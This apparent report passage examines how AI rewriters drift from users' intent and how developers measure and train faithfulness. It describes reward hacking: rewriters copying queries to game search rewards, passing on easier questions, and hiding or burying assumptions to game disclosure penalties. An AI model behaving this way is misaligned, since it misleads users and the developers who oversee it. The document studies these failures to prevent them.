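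*Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2026) used such a judge to test RATTPO, a system for improving image prompts. The judge labels changes in five elements: style, entities (the things in the picture), attributes, counts and relations. RATTPO and several other systems rewrote the same 64 prompts to make images match the text better. The judge found no drift in any of RATTPO's rewrites. The table gives the share of rewrites with drift for three of the other systems.

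| Rewriter | Style | Entities | Attributes | Counts | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAG | 15.6% | 37.5% | 35.9% | 10.9% | 31.3% |
| Promptist | 7.8% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| OPT2I | 0.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

The labels show what kind of content a rewriter tends to change. PAG and Promptist, which were trained mainly to produce attractive images, often changed what the picture should contain.

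RATTPO's zeros overstate how well it kept the user's meaning, because the judge's rules never count compatible additions as drift. In another of the paper's tests, where RATTPO also scored zero, it turned "A car drives on a road" into a prompt for a classic cream-coloured car on a sunlit Mediterranean road with olive trees and lavender fields. That rewrite would be unfaithful for a user who wanted a rainy motorway full of lorries.

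A rewrite can also pass if it drops a number without implying a different one, or drops a relation that is still plausible. The instructions conflict because the definitions count removing an entity as drift, but the final rule limits drift to rewrites that contradict a requirement or make an incompatible change.

The percentages also include prompts that couldn't have drifted. Promptist's 7.8 percent for counts means 5 of 64 prompts, but the judge marks prompts without a number as "not applicable", and these count as having no drift. If only 20 of the prompts contained a number, Promptist changed the number in a quarter of them. Even if none of the 64 prompts drifted, the true drift rate could plausibly be as high as about 4.6 percent.

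### How rewording hides a change from the judge

*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested judges by giving them rewrites with known errors. The study changed how certain, frequent or precise one claim was in each of 80 passages of English prose. For example, "roughly 1.5 percent water" became "exactly 1.5 percent". A true value of 1.49 percent would fit the first claim but not the second.

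Four models judged each change under three conditions:

1. **Bare edit.** Only the planted change differs from the original passage.
2. **Rewrite.** A model rewords the rest of the passage but keeps the altered sentence word for word.
3. **Checklist.** The judge sees the same rewrite, with instructions to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency and causal claim. Any change in certainty makes the rewrite unacceptable, even if the gist is the same.

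The judges should have rejected all the altered passages. The table shows how often they wrongly approved them.

| Judge | Bare edit | Rewrite | Rewrite with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

Among passages with valid verdicts in both conditions, rewording raised the rate of wrong approvals by 23.3 to 60.0 percentage points, and the checklist lowered it by 24.0 to 76.0 points. No judge approved a bare edit but rejected its reworded version.

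A judge can detect a change in meaning and still approve the rewrite. DeepSeek rejected a bare edit that changed "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" to "We always mistake...". It approved a reworded passage containing the same change, which it called minor. With the checklist, it rejected that passage.

The first result is strong evidence that judges can miss a changed claim when the wording around it also changes, as it does in most rewrites. A review of 24 of the reworded passages found a possible further change of meaning in 20 of them. That should have given the judges more reason to reject those passages, although in at least one case the new wording softened the planted change.

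The benefit of the checklist is less certain. Some judges may have rejected a passage because of one of the other changes, without noticing the planted one. The study's only acceptable candidates were originals with a heading added. It had no fully reworded passages that kept the meaning, so a judge that rejected every reworded passage would have gotten a perfect score. GLM with the checklist rejected 8 of the 77 passages that had only gained a heading, which suggests that stricter judging can also lead to acceptable passages being rejected.

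Only three of the study's eight comparisons met its own standards for complete data and sensible verdicts on the control passages. But the 36 missing verdicts could not have changed the direction of any of the eight effects. The passages were expository prose rather than requests to an AI system, so the error rates may not carry over. Still, changing "under" to "about" in a hotel search is the same kind of change as turning "roughly" into "exactly".

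### Judging the result against the original request

Another approach ignores the rewrite and checks whether the user got what they asked for. Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026), in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, did this for images in November 2026. Their judge sees the finished image, the original prompt and a numbered list of requirements, but never the rewrite. They report two scores:

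statement score = share of a prompt's requirements that the image meets, averaged over prompts

full-pass rate = share of images that meet every requirement

One study tested two kinds of prompt on the image model SD3.5-Medium. Some prompts only needed more detail, while others required the system to infer something. For example, a cherry tree in winter should have bare branches, but the model drew spring blossoms until a rewriter added that detail to the prompt.

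| Prompts | Measure | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need more detail | Statement score | 69.3% | 72.1% |
| Need more detail | Full-pass rate | 30.9% | 34.5% |
| Need inference | Statement score | 37.7% | 50.8% |
| Need inference | Full-pass rate | 11.9% | 20.1% |

This is better evidence for rewriting than the comparison by Sarkar and colleagues, because here a rewriter can't improve its score by replacing the user's task with an easier one. In their comparison, the judge saw each answer after the version of the message, original or rewritten, that it responded to. The full-pass rates also show failures that an average can hide. Even with rewriting, four in five images that required inference failed at least one requirement.

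Abdulrahman and colleagues checked their judge against stronger models. Its verdicts matched GPT-6 Sol's on 90.2 percent of requirements for general prompts and 86.2 percent for prompts that needed inference. GPT-6 Sol's verdicts matched Gemini 3.1 Pro's on 93.4 percent of requirements for general prompts. No humans took part in this comparison, so it can't rule out mistakes that all the models share.

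The judge scores extra content only if a requirement mentions it. For example, the rewriter's prompt for the cherry tree also suggested a pale grey or overcast sky, which would not affect the score. The statement score is therefore a kind of recall and does not measure precision.

A result reflects the executor's work as well as the rewriter's. If a hotel search returns a room above a nightclub, the rewriter may have dropped "quiet", or the search engine may have ignored it. Developers have to read the rewrite to find out. A bad rewrite can also produce a good result by chance, for example when it leaves out free cancellation but the first hotel on the list offers it anyway.

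Rules about how to do a task are especially easy to miss this way. In one of Salle and colleagues' tests, agents had to recreate a computer program without copying it, using the internet or building on the original. On average, about one of these three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. But summarizing more often made no measurable difference to the task scores of the two models with the largest context windows, so a developer who looked only at the finished programs could have concluded that the summaries were fine.

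### When nobody recorded what the user meant

The user is the best judge of their own intent. A product could show people each rewrite before using it and record how many they accept:

acceptance rate = rewrites accepted without changes / rewrites shown

People may skim the rewrite, though, and a missing requirement is harder to spot than a wrong one. They may also change their minds after seeing the options. It is easier to ask users to judge the results, but they can't judge hotels that the search excluded. Having users list their requirements before they see the rewrite would help, but that is too much work for everyday requests.

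Most chat logs therefore contain what people typed but no reliable record of what they meant. All the measures above need something to compare the rewrite with, and researchers have three main substitutes for the missing record:

| Substitute | Where the intent comes from | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden full specification | Researchers write a complete task, then hide part of it | Covers only gaps they thought of, usually with one correct answer |
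| Simulated user | A model knows the full task and plays the user | Too cooperative and too clear |
| Later corrections | Real users complain or rephrase | Misses errors that users don't notice or report |

**Hidden specifications** make grading easy, but they can favour requests with an obvious meaning. Abdulrahman and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash write prompts together with the outcome each image should show. A second check kept only 52 percent of 26,509 prompts, partly because it removed those with several equally plausible outcomes. This makes the grading fairer, but it leaves out cases like a traveller who types "java guide" meaning the island, so a rewriter that always chooses the most common interpretation will do well on such a test.

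Liu and colleagues deliberately kept the ambiguity. In one task, the user asks which coaches had "disappointing seasons". The hidden specification defines this as the team losing more games than it won over the full season, but the phrase could also refer to away games or to the coach's own record. A system can reasonably guess wrong, so the test is fair only because it lets the system ask questions.

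**Simulated users** can answer those questions, but they don't behave much like real people. Jeong, Lee and colleagues explain in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) that simulated users write longer and more formal messages and tend to keep going until the task is done, while real users often give up. A test with simulated users therefore gives the rewriter more information and more chances to recover from mistakes.

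Jeong and colleagues also had models read 735 real conversations one turn at a time and predict when the user would leave. Every user had left after the eighth turn. GPT 5.4 predicted a departure in only 26.0 percent of the conversations and got the exact turn right in 3.9 percent. The researchers then adjusted the internal activity of a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to make it behave more like a user. This raised the share of conversations in which it predicted a departure from 48.4 percent to as much as 66.8 percent. At that setting, it was no better at predicting the exact turn, and many of its predictions came far too early.

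**Later corrections** come from real people with real goals, but counting them underestimates the error rate. Suppose 10 percent of rewrites are unfaithful, users notice half of these, and half of the users who notice say so. The log would then show an error rate of 2.5 percent. It would also overrepresent omissions that affect the visible results, because users rarely notice an added condition that hides acceptable results. Corrections can also make a good rewriter look bad, because a user who writes "actually, make it the 13th" may have changed their mind.

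These biases differ, so using more than one substitute helps. If a rewriter does well on hidden specifications but users often correct it, it probably struggles with gaps that the test's writers didn't think of. Researchers can also record intent directly, at least for a small sample, as in *ThoughtTrace*, where participants privately noted why they sent each message.

### A minimal test report

A useful test report should count omissions, additions and undisclosed changes separately. For the four-star hotel query, it might look like this:

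| Count | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | Requirements the rewriter dropped, weakened or replaced | 4 of 6 requirements |
| Additions | Unsupported conditions that the user might reject | 4 of 6 conditions |
| Undisclosed changes | Changes the system didn't tell the user about | 6 of 6 changes |
| Serious losses | Lost requirements that could cause lasting harm, by name | Free cancellation |

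There are six changes rather than eight because the price and the location each appear as both an omission and an addition. If the system had told the user, "I looked only at four-star hotels", the number of undisclosed changes would fall to five. The other counts would stay the same, because the search would still exclude the three-star hotels.

Combining the counts of lost requirements and added conditions into one score would let a rewriter offset lost requirements by adding fewer conditions. But adding fewer conditions doesn't help a user who asked for a refundable room and got a non-refundable one because the rewrite dropped that requirement.

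The report should also say how reliable the checker is. Developers can measure this by giving it some rewrites with planted errors and some full paraphrases that keep the meaning, then counting the errors it misses and the good rewrites it rejects. If it never rejects a good rewrite:

true error rate = reported error rate / share of errors the checker catches

Without the checklist, DeepSeek detected about 22 percent of the planted changes in Kaliutau's reworded passages. If a checker with that detection rate flagged errors in 2 percent of rewrites, about 9 percent would actually contain errors.

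## Training a rewriter to stay faithful

Developers can train a rewriter on any result they can score automatically. Most score the executor's output, because a program can easily check an answer or a search ranking. A rewriter trained this way learns to write whatever helps the executor score well, which usually but not always overlaps with what the user meant.

### The training loop

Most of the methods below use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to do the things that earned high rewards. For a rewriter, one round usually works like this:

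1. **Sample.** The rewriter writes several versions of the same request, often eight.
2. **Run.** The executor acts on each version. It is usually frozen, meaning that training doesn't change it.
3. **Score.** A program or another model gives each result a reward.
4. **Reinforce.** Training makes the rewrites that beat the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rewrite What Matters*, used this loop to help a model answer questions in many languages. Their rewriter first decides how much of a question to translate, then how to organize its facts, and finally how to clear up anything ambiguous. The reward depends only on the outcome:

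reward = accuracy of the executor's answer to the rewrite, judged against a reference answer

One small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, served as both rewriter and executor. On grade-school math problems in 11 languages, its average accuracy was 65.2 percent with the original questions, 68.7 percent when every question was translated, and 73.9 percent with the rewrites. With the rewrites, accuracy also rose from 75.6 to 80.2 percent on a reading test and from 73.6 to 77.6 percent on a test of everyday cause and effect. The rewriter also helped other executors, including a larger model it had not been trained with.

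When Qi and colleagues removed the step that clears up ambiguity, accuracy on the math problems fell by only 0.8 points, probably because math problems written for a test contain little ambiguity. Removing the translation step lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The results are good evidence that an outcome reward can teach a model to reword complete questions, but they don't show much about vague ones.

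### Changes that cost nothing

The prompt in that study tells the rewriter to preserve all facts, numbers and constraints. The reward doesn't check whether it did. In an invented example, a user writes "A baker who uses only local flour makes 12 loaves an hour. How many does she make in 5 hours?" and the rewriter samples four versions:

| Rewrite | Executor's answer | Reward | Reward minus group average |
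|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every detail | 60 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Drops the local flour | 60 | 1 | +0.25 |
| "What is 12 × 5?" | 60 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Changes 12 loaves to 20 | 100 | 0 | −0.75 |

Training would discourage only the rewrite with the wrong number. "What is 12 × 5?" gets the same reward as the faithful version, although the rewriter has solved most of the user's problem and passed on a different question. The prompt also forbids the rewriter to solve the problem, but a rewriter that broke this rule and got the answer right would lose no reward.

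This doesn't hurt a user who only wants the number, but it matters when the reference answer captures less than the user asked for. The reward penalizes intent drift only when the drift changes the graded answer. Suppose a training set for hotel searches lists one correct hotel for each request. A rewriter that drops "free cancellation" still gets the full reward whenever that hotel comes up, and it may get the reward more often, because a looser search can be easier to satisfy.

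### Rewards based on rank

In search, a simple reward for getting the right result is often too sparse to learn from, since most early rewrites leave the right passage far down the list. *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* therefore uses a reward that improves gradually with the passage's rank:

rank 1 to 10: reward = 2 − (rank − 1) / 9

rank 11 to 100: reward = 1 − (rank − 11) / 89

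below rank 100: reward = 0

Moving the right passage from rank 60 to rank 15 raises the reward from 0.45 to 0.96. A measure based only on the top ten results would give zero both times, so training wouldn't reward the improvement.

The method lets a 4-billion-parameter model search up to five times, reading the top passages before it writes the next query. The reward depends only on the last query. Results are given as mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right passage, on a scale from 0 to 100. On conversations that often switch topic, using the user's last message alone as the query scored 2.1. The rewriter scored 19.4 after learning from a larger model's examples, and 41.4 after reinforcement learning.

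That is a large gain, and much of it must come from recovering the user's intent. If a rewriter resolves "it" to the wrong film, its query will rarely retrieve the right passage, so a ranking reward penalizes many misreadings. The reward works less well when a request has more than one reasonable reading.

### One reference answer per question

In the earlier example, 100 people search for "java guide", 80 of them for the programming language and 20 for the island. The table below shows how the search engine might rank the best programming page and the best travel page. The last two columns use the rank-based reward.

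| Query | Programming page | Travel page | Reward if only the programming page counts | Average reward if each person's own page counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "java guide" | Rank 3 | Rank 6 | 1.78 | 1.71 |
| "Java programming guide for beginners" | Rank 1 | Below 100 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| "Java island travel guide" | Below 100 | Rank 1 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

If the training set has only one reference page for the query, and that page is about programming, the rewriter gets the highest reward by assuming the common meaning. What the travelers wanted has no effect on the reward. The unchanged query would score highest if the training set recorded what each person wanted, because it keeps both pages in the top ten.

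Better labels wouldn't be enough with an accuracy reward. When the executor gives one answer per question, a programming answer is right for 80 percent of these people and a travel answer for 20 percent, so guessing programming still earns the most reward. Neither reward gives credit for asking which Java the person means or for telling them which one the system chose. Over many such questions, the rewriter would learn to guess the more popular meaning without telling the person.

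### Queries that only a search engine could like

A rewriter can also learn patterns that suit one search engine but make little sense to a person. In *Generalized Reinforcement Learning for Retriever-Specific Query Rewriter with Unstructured Real-World Documents*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained four rewriters, each for a different search system, on a telecom company's internal documents. The reward was a ranking score for the top three results, minus a penalty for text outside the marked query.

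In one example, a user wants to monitor a pet through a smart-home app and asks how to cover the camera for privacy. The rewrite, translated from Korean, repeatedly states that the camera cover function, or the method for using it, "needs to be expanded". It reads like a demand for new features rather than a request for instructions. Yet the rewriter that produced it raised the average ranking score on its own search system from 73.8 to 82.1. Its rewrites there averaged 504 characters, compared with 191 for the original queries. The deduction didn't discourage the repetition because it didn't penalize repetition inside the marked query.

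The habits mostly didn't transfer. Cha and colleagues also tried each rewriter on the three search systems it hadn't trained with, and in ten of the twelve combinations it did worse than the user's own words. The rewriter trained for semantic search, which matches meanings, cut keyword search's score from 72.9 to 10.3. Training caused only part of that drop, since the same model scored 20.0 there before any training. But if these rewriters had learned to state the user's intent more clearly, they should have helped more than one search system. A developer can test for this by swapping the executor and checking whether the rewrites still help.

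### Learning to copy, and the penalty for it

Rewriters can also earn high rewards by copying the user's query unchanged. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reproduced earlier training methods and found that the models tended to settle on this. Modern search engines already handled the original queries well, and even sensible rewrites often lowered the score, so copying was the safe choice.

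The researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the developers intended. To prevent it, they gave the model a prompt that encourages rewriting, and subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the rewrite was identical to the original:

reward = search score − p, if the rewrite is identical to the original query

reward = search score, otherwise

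They tested the two measures on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The search score is nDCG@10, the ranking measure used earlier, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Training setup | Search score | Queries changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that says to keep a query if no better one exists | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| Prompt that encourages rewriting | 0.694 | 95.1% |
| The same prompt, plus a penalty of 0.02 for copying | 0.692 | 99.8% |

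The encouraging prompt accounts for the whole improvement. The penalty made the model change nearly all of the remaining queries, and the score fell slightly. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the original queries were already the best available. The drop is too small to prove that, but the explanation is plausible.

Copying the user's question unchanged is a hack only in some cases. It fails the user when the question is "Are they worth it in an old house?", because the query alone doesn't show a search engine what "they" means. When the question is complete and well worded, copying is usually correct. A penalty for copying would apply to all of the roughly 58 percent of queries that the WeChat system described earlier leaves as typed.

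The penalty can also favor a rewrite that makes the search worse. If the original query scores 0.90, copying it receives a reward of 0.88 after the deduction, so a rewrite that lowers the search score to 0.89 receives a higher reward. And since the penalty applies only to identical text, adding a question mark is enough to avoid it. The 99.8 percent figure may therefore include trivial changes.

Developers could encourage exploration more directly by requiring a few of the samples in each group to differ from the original, then scoring every sample without a penalty. The rewriter would still try alternatives, but copying the original would score highest whenever it gave the best results. *SAGE* doesn't test this approach.

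Some drift enters through the examples that developers give the model. *SAGE*'s prompt gives, as an example of good expansion, a rewrite of "COVID policy 2021" into a query about "government travel and quarantine policies", which is too narrow for someone who wanted to know about schools or vaccines. Reinforcement learning starts from such examples, and a search reward corrects the drift only if it leads to the wrong documents.

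### Adding similarity to the reward

An obvious remedy is to include meaning in the reward. Khatibi, Wang and Rahmani (2025), in *CDF-RAG*, did this in a system that answers questions about causes, many of them medical. Its reward combines four scores between 0 and 1:

reward = λ₁ × relevance + λ₂ × causal depth + λ₃ × similarity to the original query + λ₄ × (1 − hallucination rate)

Causal depth measures how many linked causes the search uncovers, and the λs are weights the developer chooses. An off-topic query gets a lower similarity score, even if it finds documents that look useful.

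Because the reward adds the scores, a gain in one can offset a loss in another. Suppose all four weights are 0.25. A rewriter changes "under 150 euros" to "about 150 euros", which lowers the similarity by 0.05 and raises the relevance by 0.10 because more hotels match. The total reward goes up by 0.0125. As the earlier comparison of measures showed, changing one word barely affects embedding similarity, so a developer would have to weight it very heavily to protect the price limit. That weight would also reduce the reward for useful rewording.

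CDF-RAG's similarity term also has limited influence over the wording. The policy trained on the reward chooses only whether to expand, simplify or decompose a question, with no option to leave it unchanged. A language model then writes the new version. The reward can discourage expansion when expansion tends to drift, but it doesn't train the language model to keep particular words.

The instructions for those three operations require the model to preserve the user's original intent, but the example of simplification drops half of the request. The original question is why diabetes damages the kidneys of elderly patients and what makes the damage get worse over the years. The simplified question is only how diabetes causes the damage.

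Khatibi and colleagues report that the complete system beat five other methods on all four of their datasets. With GPT-4 on medical exam questions, it reached 94 percent accuracy, compared with 78 percent for the next best method. In a stepwise test, adding trained query refinement raised the F1 score, a measure of answer quality, from 0.68 to 0.74. That step introduced the whole reward at once, and the researchers never trained the system without the similarity term, so these results don't show whether that term had any effect.

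The researchers' own similarity measure doesn't settle it either. The similarity between the original and refined queries reportedly rose from 0.55 to 0.62 when they added refinement. But the baseline didn't refine queries, so it should have scored 1, the similarity of a query to itself. The figure rose further when the researchers added a step that corrects the final answer, which shouldn't affect the query.

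### Checking the picture against the user's prompt

A more detailed reward is based on whether the result has what the user requested. *PromptEnhancer* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes a rewriter trained for Tencent's image generator HunyuanImage 2.1. The rewriter writes eight versions of each user prompt, and the generator draws an image from each version. A third model, AlignEvaluator, scores how well each image matches the user's original prompt.

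The researchers trained AlignEvaluator on images that people or models had marked for 24 kinds of success and failure, including counting, negation and which color belongs to which object. If a user asks for beef noodles without scallions and the rewriter drops the exclusion, the image will probably contain scallions and receive a lower reward. This comes much closer to rewarding faithfulness than a single score for overall resemblance does.

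The trained rewriter raised the generator's accuracy in following prompts by an average of 5.1 percentage points across the 24 categories. Accuracy improved in 20 of them, including by 15.0 points for counting and 17.2 for deliberately impossible scenes. It fell in two, by 0.7 points for text placement and 0.9 for interactions without contact, such as one person looking at another. *PromptEnhancer* suggests that rewriting may add too much detail to some simple requests.

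These gains come from comparing the full rewriter with no rewriter. The rewriter had already been trained on about 485,000 examples before reinforcement learning began, and the published comparison doesn't separate the two stages or test a simpler reward. So the detailed evaluator is a sensible design, but how much it contributed to the gains is unknown.

The 24 categories cover what a prompt asks for, but not content added without a request. The model that writes the training examples is instructed to assume a photographic style unless the user mentions a style or the content suggests another. A user who would have preferred a drawing but didn't say so gets a photograph, and the evaluator has no category for marking this as an error.

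FaithRewriter, a system that Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe in *Seeing is Believing*, uses images in a different way. It starts from the observation that a prompt can read well and still produce a bad picture. For instance, when a prompt describes an aquarium "scaled to the size of a coffee table", an ordinary rewrite leads the generator to draw an actual coffee table. The researchers built training examples in five steps:

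1. A language model rewrites the user's prompt, and an image generator draws the result.
2. A model that can read images looks for a clear failure and identifies the part of the rewrite that caused it.
3. The same model corrects the rewrite, with instructions not to remove objects, change their attributes or add unrelated details.
4. The generator draws the corrected version.
5. A strict judge checks that the failure is gone, that the user's original intent survives, and that no new error has appeared.

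Only 35 to 45 percent of the candidate prompts yielded an example that passed all the checks. A small rewriter was first trained on the corrected versions, then trained with direct preference optimization to favor each corrected rewrite over the faulty one. Both rewrites are long and fluent, so the model can't succeed just by favoring longer text.

The table shows how much each part contributed with a 7-billion-parameter rewriter. The score is the share of questions about an image's contents for which GPT-4o judged the result correct.

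| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary rewrites, text only | 68.15 |
| The model criticizes its own rewrites, text only | 68.29 |
| Corrections based on the image, unchecked | 70.63 |
| Corrections that pass all the checks | 72.18 |
| The same, plus learning from the faulty versions | 73.41 |

Self-criticism without an image barely helped, presumably because the model that missed a problem in its own prompt missed it again on a second reading. Looking at the image helped most, and the checks added another 1.6 points. The table groups the check on the user's intent with the other two, so it doesn't show how much that check alone helped.

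Human raters agreed with the ranking. Sixty-two participants ranked four images for each of 60 prompts, from most to least faithful to the original prompt. FaithRewriter's images had an average rank of 1.41, compared with 2.36 for ordinary trained rewriting and 3.55 for the unchanged prompts.

This is the best evidence in the group that training can improve faithfulness to an explicit prompt, but it is skewed toward prompts that need work. The researchers discarded every case in which the first rewrite caused no clear failure, so the training data contained only long, corrected prompts and no examples of leaving a prompt alone. The paper also counts implausible physics as a failure, such as water hanging in mid-air under an upturned glass. That is usually an error, but an illustrator who wanted a surreal picture would have to say so very clearly.

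### Translating without embellishing

The Boogu Team's *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on an open image generator, addresses that gap with a rule that the rewriter should leave a prompt essentially unchanged if the prompt is already clear and free of conflicts. It describes a good rewriter as a translator of the user's intent rather than an "enhancer" that expands every prompt. According to the report, rewriting under this rule "can only help and never hurt".

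That would be true of a rewriter that always recognized a clear prompt and always resolved an unclear one correctly, but a real rewriter can get either wrong. The rule is still a useful correction to a penalty for copying, because it makes leaving the prompt unchanged the default and requires a reason for any change.

*Boogu-Image-0.1* presents this as a design principle and doesn't describe a training reward that enforces it. The results don't test it in isolation either. On a benchmark, using the system's reasoning-based rewriter raised the base model's overall score from 51.00 to 53.73 with English prompts and from 50.96 to 53.57 with Chinese prompts. The largest gain was in creativity, where the Chinese score rose from 48.62 to 56.74, while the score for following the prompt rose from 52.91 to 55.99. A strict translator might be expected to improve prompt-following more than creativity,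 although the benchmark may contain many prompts that invite invention.

In one of the report's examples, a user types "Newton's Laws of Motion Poster", and the rewriter adds a dark blue chalkboard, a shopping cart, a rocket launch and a footer. The rule permits all of this because the prompt was vague. But a teacher who planned to print the poster might have wanted a white background, which would use far less ink. So besides recognizing that a request is vague enough to add to, the rewriter has to guess well what the user wants, or ask.

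A developer could include clear prompts among the training examples and reward the rewriter for returning them unchanged. Tests would need to measure how often the rewriter changes a clear prompt and also how often it leaves an unclear one alone, because a rewriter that copied every prompt would get a perfect score on the first measure.

### Training a model to ask

When a request really does leave something out, no reward for better wording can supply it. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to ask for the missing details. They began with long descriptions of photographs, divided each into separate details, and hid between 1 and 15 of them. A simulated user knew the full description but answered only what the model asked. The model then wrote a prompt for an image generator and received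 this reward:

reward = hidden details present in the final prompt / all hidden details

Training compared 32 conversations for each description. Most of them included the details anyone could guess, so those details made little difference to the comparison. Questions that brought out something unexpected earned the most reward.

| Model | Details recovered without asking | Details recovered with one question per hidden detail |
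|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.8% | 27.7% |
| Trained with patient users | 13.6% | 78.2% |
| Trained with users who may stop answering | 18.2% | 76.4% |

This result is convincing because training hardly changed how much the models recovered without questions (first column), so they had learned to ask better questions, not just to guess better. Practice with impatient users brought no clear benefit, even in tests with impatient users.

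The trained models asked too few questions when they could decide when to stop. They could ask up to two questions per hidden detail, but on average they got between 0.5 and 4.8 fewer answers than when the number of questions was fixed. The share of details they recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. The reward didn't penalize questions, so training to save the user's time can't explain this. A likelier reason is that training always fixed the number of questions, so the models never practiced deciding whether to ask another.

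M R and colleagues also tested the model trained with patient users on 76 people, who tried to recreate a photograph by writing a prompt and answering questions for as long as they liked. The similarity between the description and the reference rose by an average of 0.035 with the trained model and 0.018 with the untrained one. People using the trained model answered 2.8 questions per picture, compared with 4.9 with the untrained one, and finished in about 7.3 minutes rather than 8.9. However, each question was longer, and the conversations contained more words overall. Participants could also look at the target photograph the whole time, which makes questions much easier to answer than they are for someone still deciding what they want.

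The reward counts only the hidden details that the final prompt recovers. It doesn't measure whether the prompt kept what the user had already said, because the researchers instructed the model to preserve those details and assumed that it would. A prompt that recovered every hidden detail but also added a dog the user hadn't asked for would still get the maximum reward. In the human study, participants didn't see the prompt that the model wrote from their answers. A model that asks excellent questions can therefore still change the request afterwards without the user knowing.

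### A penalty for silence

None of the training rewards described above gives a model credit for telling the user what it assumed. The rewards are for correct answers, high rankings, accurate pictures or good questions. A rewriter that guesses correctly gets the same reward whether or not it states its guess, and it could get more by hiding the guess if stating it makes the answer look less confident to a judge.

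A reward for disclosure is easy to write down. The following formula and its numbers are an illustration and don't come from any experiment:

reward = task score − 0.05 × unsupported additions − 0.2 × undisclosed additions

In the hotel search, "four-star" would count as an unsupported addition.

| Rewrite | Task score | Unsupported additions | Undisclosed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds two conditions silently | 0.90 | 2 | 2 | 0.40 |
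| Adds two conditions and says so | 0.85 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Adds nothing | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

The silent rewrite has the best task score and by far the worst reward. Disclosing additions isn't enough to earn the highest reward, because each addition carries a small penalty even when the user knows about it. A disclosed addition increases the reward only if it raises the task score by more than 0.05, and a silent one only if it raises the score by more than 0.25.

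All of this depends on a checker that notices the additions. If the checker finds a share s of the undisclosed ones, the average penalty for each is 0.25 × s. The penalty for a disclosed addition is always 0.05, since the rewriter has pointed it out. Staying silent therefore brings a lower average penalty when the checker finds fewer than 20 percent of undisclosed additions. In Kaliutau's test, one judge without a checklist caught only about 22 percent of the planted changes in reworded passages. With a checker that weak, the formula would give the rewriter almost no reason to disclose additions, and raising the penalty for silence would help only if the checker still caught some of them.

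A model could also satisfy the formula without helping the user, most simply by burying the important assumption. If there is no penalty for disclosures, the rewriter can list twenty of them, starting with "I assumed you want a room with a bed" and mentioning the four stars near the end. This discloses every addition, but few people will read that far. A penalty of 0.01 per statement would total 0.20 for the list but only 0.01 for one useful sentence.

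A rewriter could also get credit for a vague statement such as "I made some assumptions about your preferences", which doesn't tell the user what to correct. A developer could prevent this by giving credit only when the statement names the added condition, as in "I looked only at four-star hotels". The statement also has to reach the user. Some of the agents in *Ambig-DS* noted an ambiguity in their reasoning or code but never invited the user to correct their choice.

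The formula also doesn't penalize omissions. A rewriter trained to stop adding "four-star" could start dropping "free cancellation" instead, which may be worse for the user. Any version used in practice would need to penalize lost and weakened requirements too, and handle prohibitions separately.

Grading the rewriter's statements of its assumptions will probably always leave some loophole, so a developer could instead grade what happens after the user reads them. The method M R and colleagues used to train a model to ask questions could be adapted for this, because its simulated user knows the full request. The rewriter would state its assumptions, the simulated user would correct any wrong ones, and the reward would depend on the result after the corrections. A buried or vague statement would then earn little reward, provided that the simulated user stopped reading after a sentence or two,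 as many real users do.

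## Keeping the original request in force after the rewrite

Even a well-trained rewriter will sometimes change a request, so a system also needs ways to limit the harm. It can send the user's original words with the rewrite, show the user what changed, keep a list of the requirements that still apply, or check actions against the original request. These are listed roughly from weakest to strongest. Sending the original helps only if the executor notices a mismatch, while a check before each action can stop a mistake that no agent noticed.

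### Sending the original beside the rewrite

*Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* describes a system that answers questions in a conversation by searching documents. It joins the user's last message to the rewrite and uses the combined text to search and to write the answer. On the development data, the search's ranking score was 0.351 with the last message alone, 0.414 with the rewrite alone and 0.415 with both, so nearly all of the improvement over the last message alone came from the rewrite.

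The score rose a little more, from 0.581 with the rewrite alone to 0.592 with both the rewrite and the original request. The paper suggests that a rewrite can push the model toward the rewriter's interpretation, while the user's words keep it on the question. That is plausible, but the gain is small, and the score doesn't measure whether the answer fits what the user meant.

The original request may be more useful to an executor that can reason about a mismatch. In the study by Stojanovska and colleagues, when GPT-5 wrote a request for a film instead of a novel, the executor could have seen from the user's own question that "film" was only a guess. The brief should also say that the user's words take priority, since an executor might otherwise follow whichever text is more detailed.

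Forwarding a 19-word hotel request adds almost nothing to the next model's context, but a request that depends on earlier messages may need the whole conversation. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an ordinary subagent starts with a fresh context, while a "fork" inherits everything, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). If a conversation is 50,000 tokens long, five forks start with 250,000 tokens of context between them. They also inherit every abandoned idea and withdrawn condition.

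### Showing the user what changed

Only the user knows whether "four-star" is a welcome addition, but it isn't easy to spot in a rewrite that doesn't mark its changes. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) tested a feature that rewrites earlier parts of a conversation. Participants often found the result cleaner and easier to reread. Their comments also suggested a need for views that mark the changes, a version history and clearer reminders of the active constraints.

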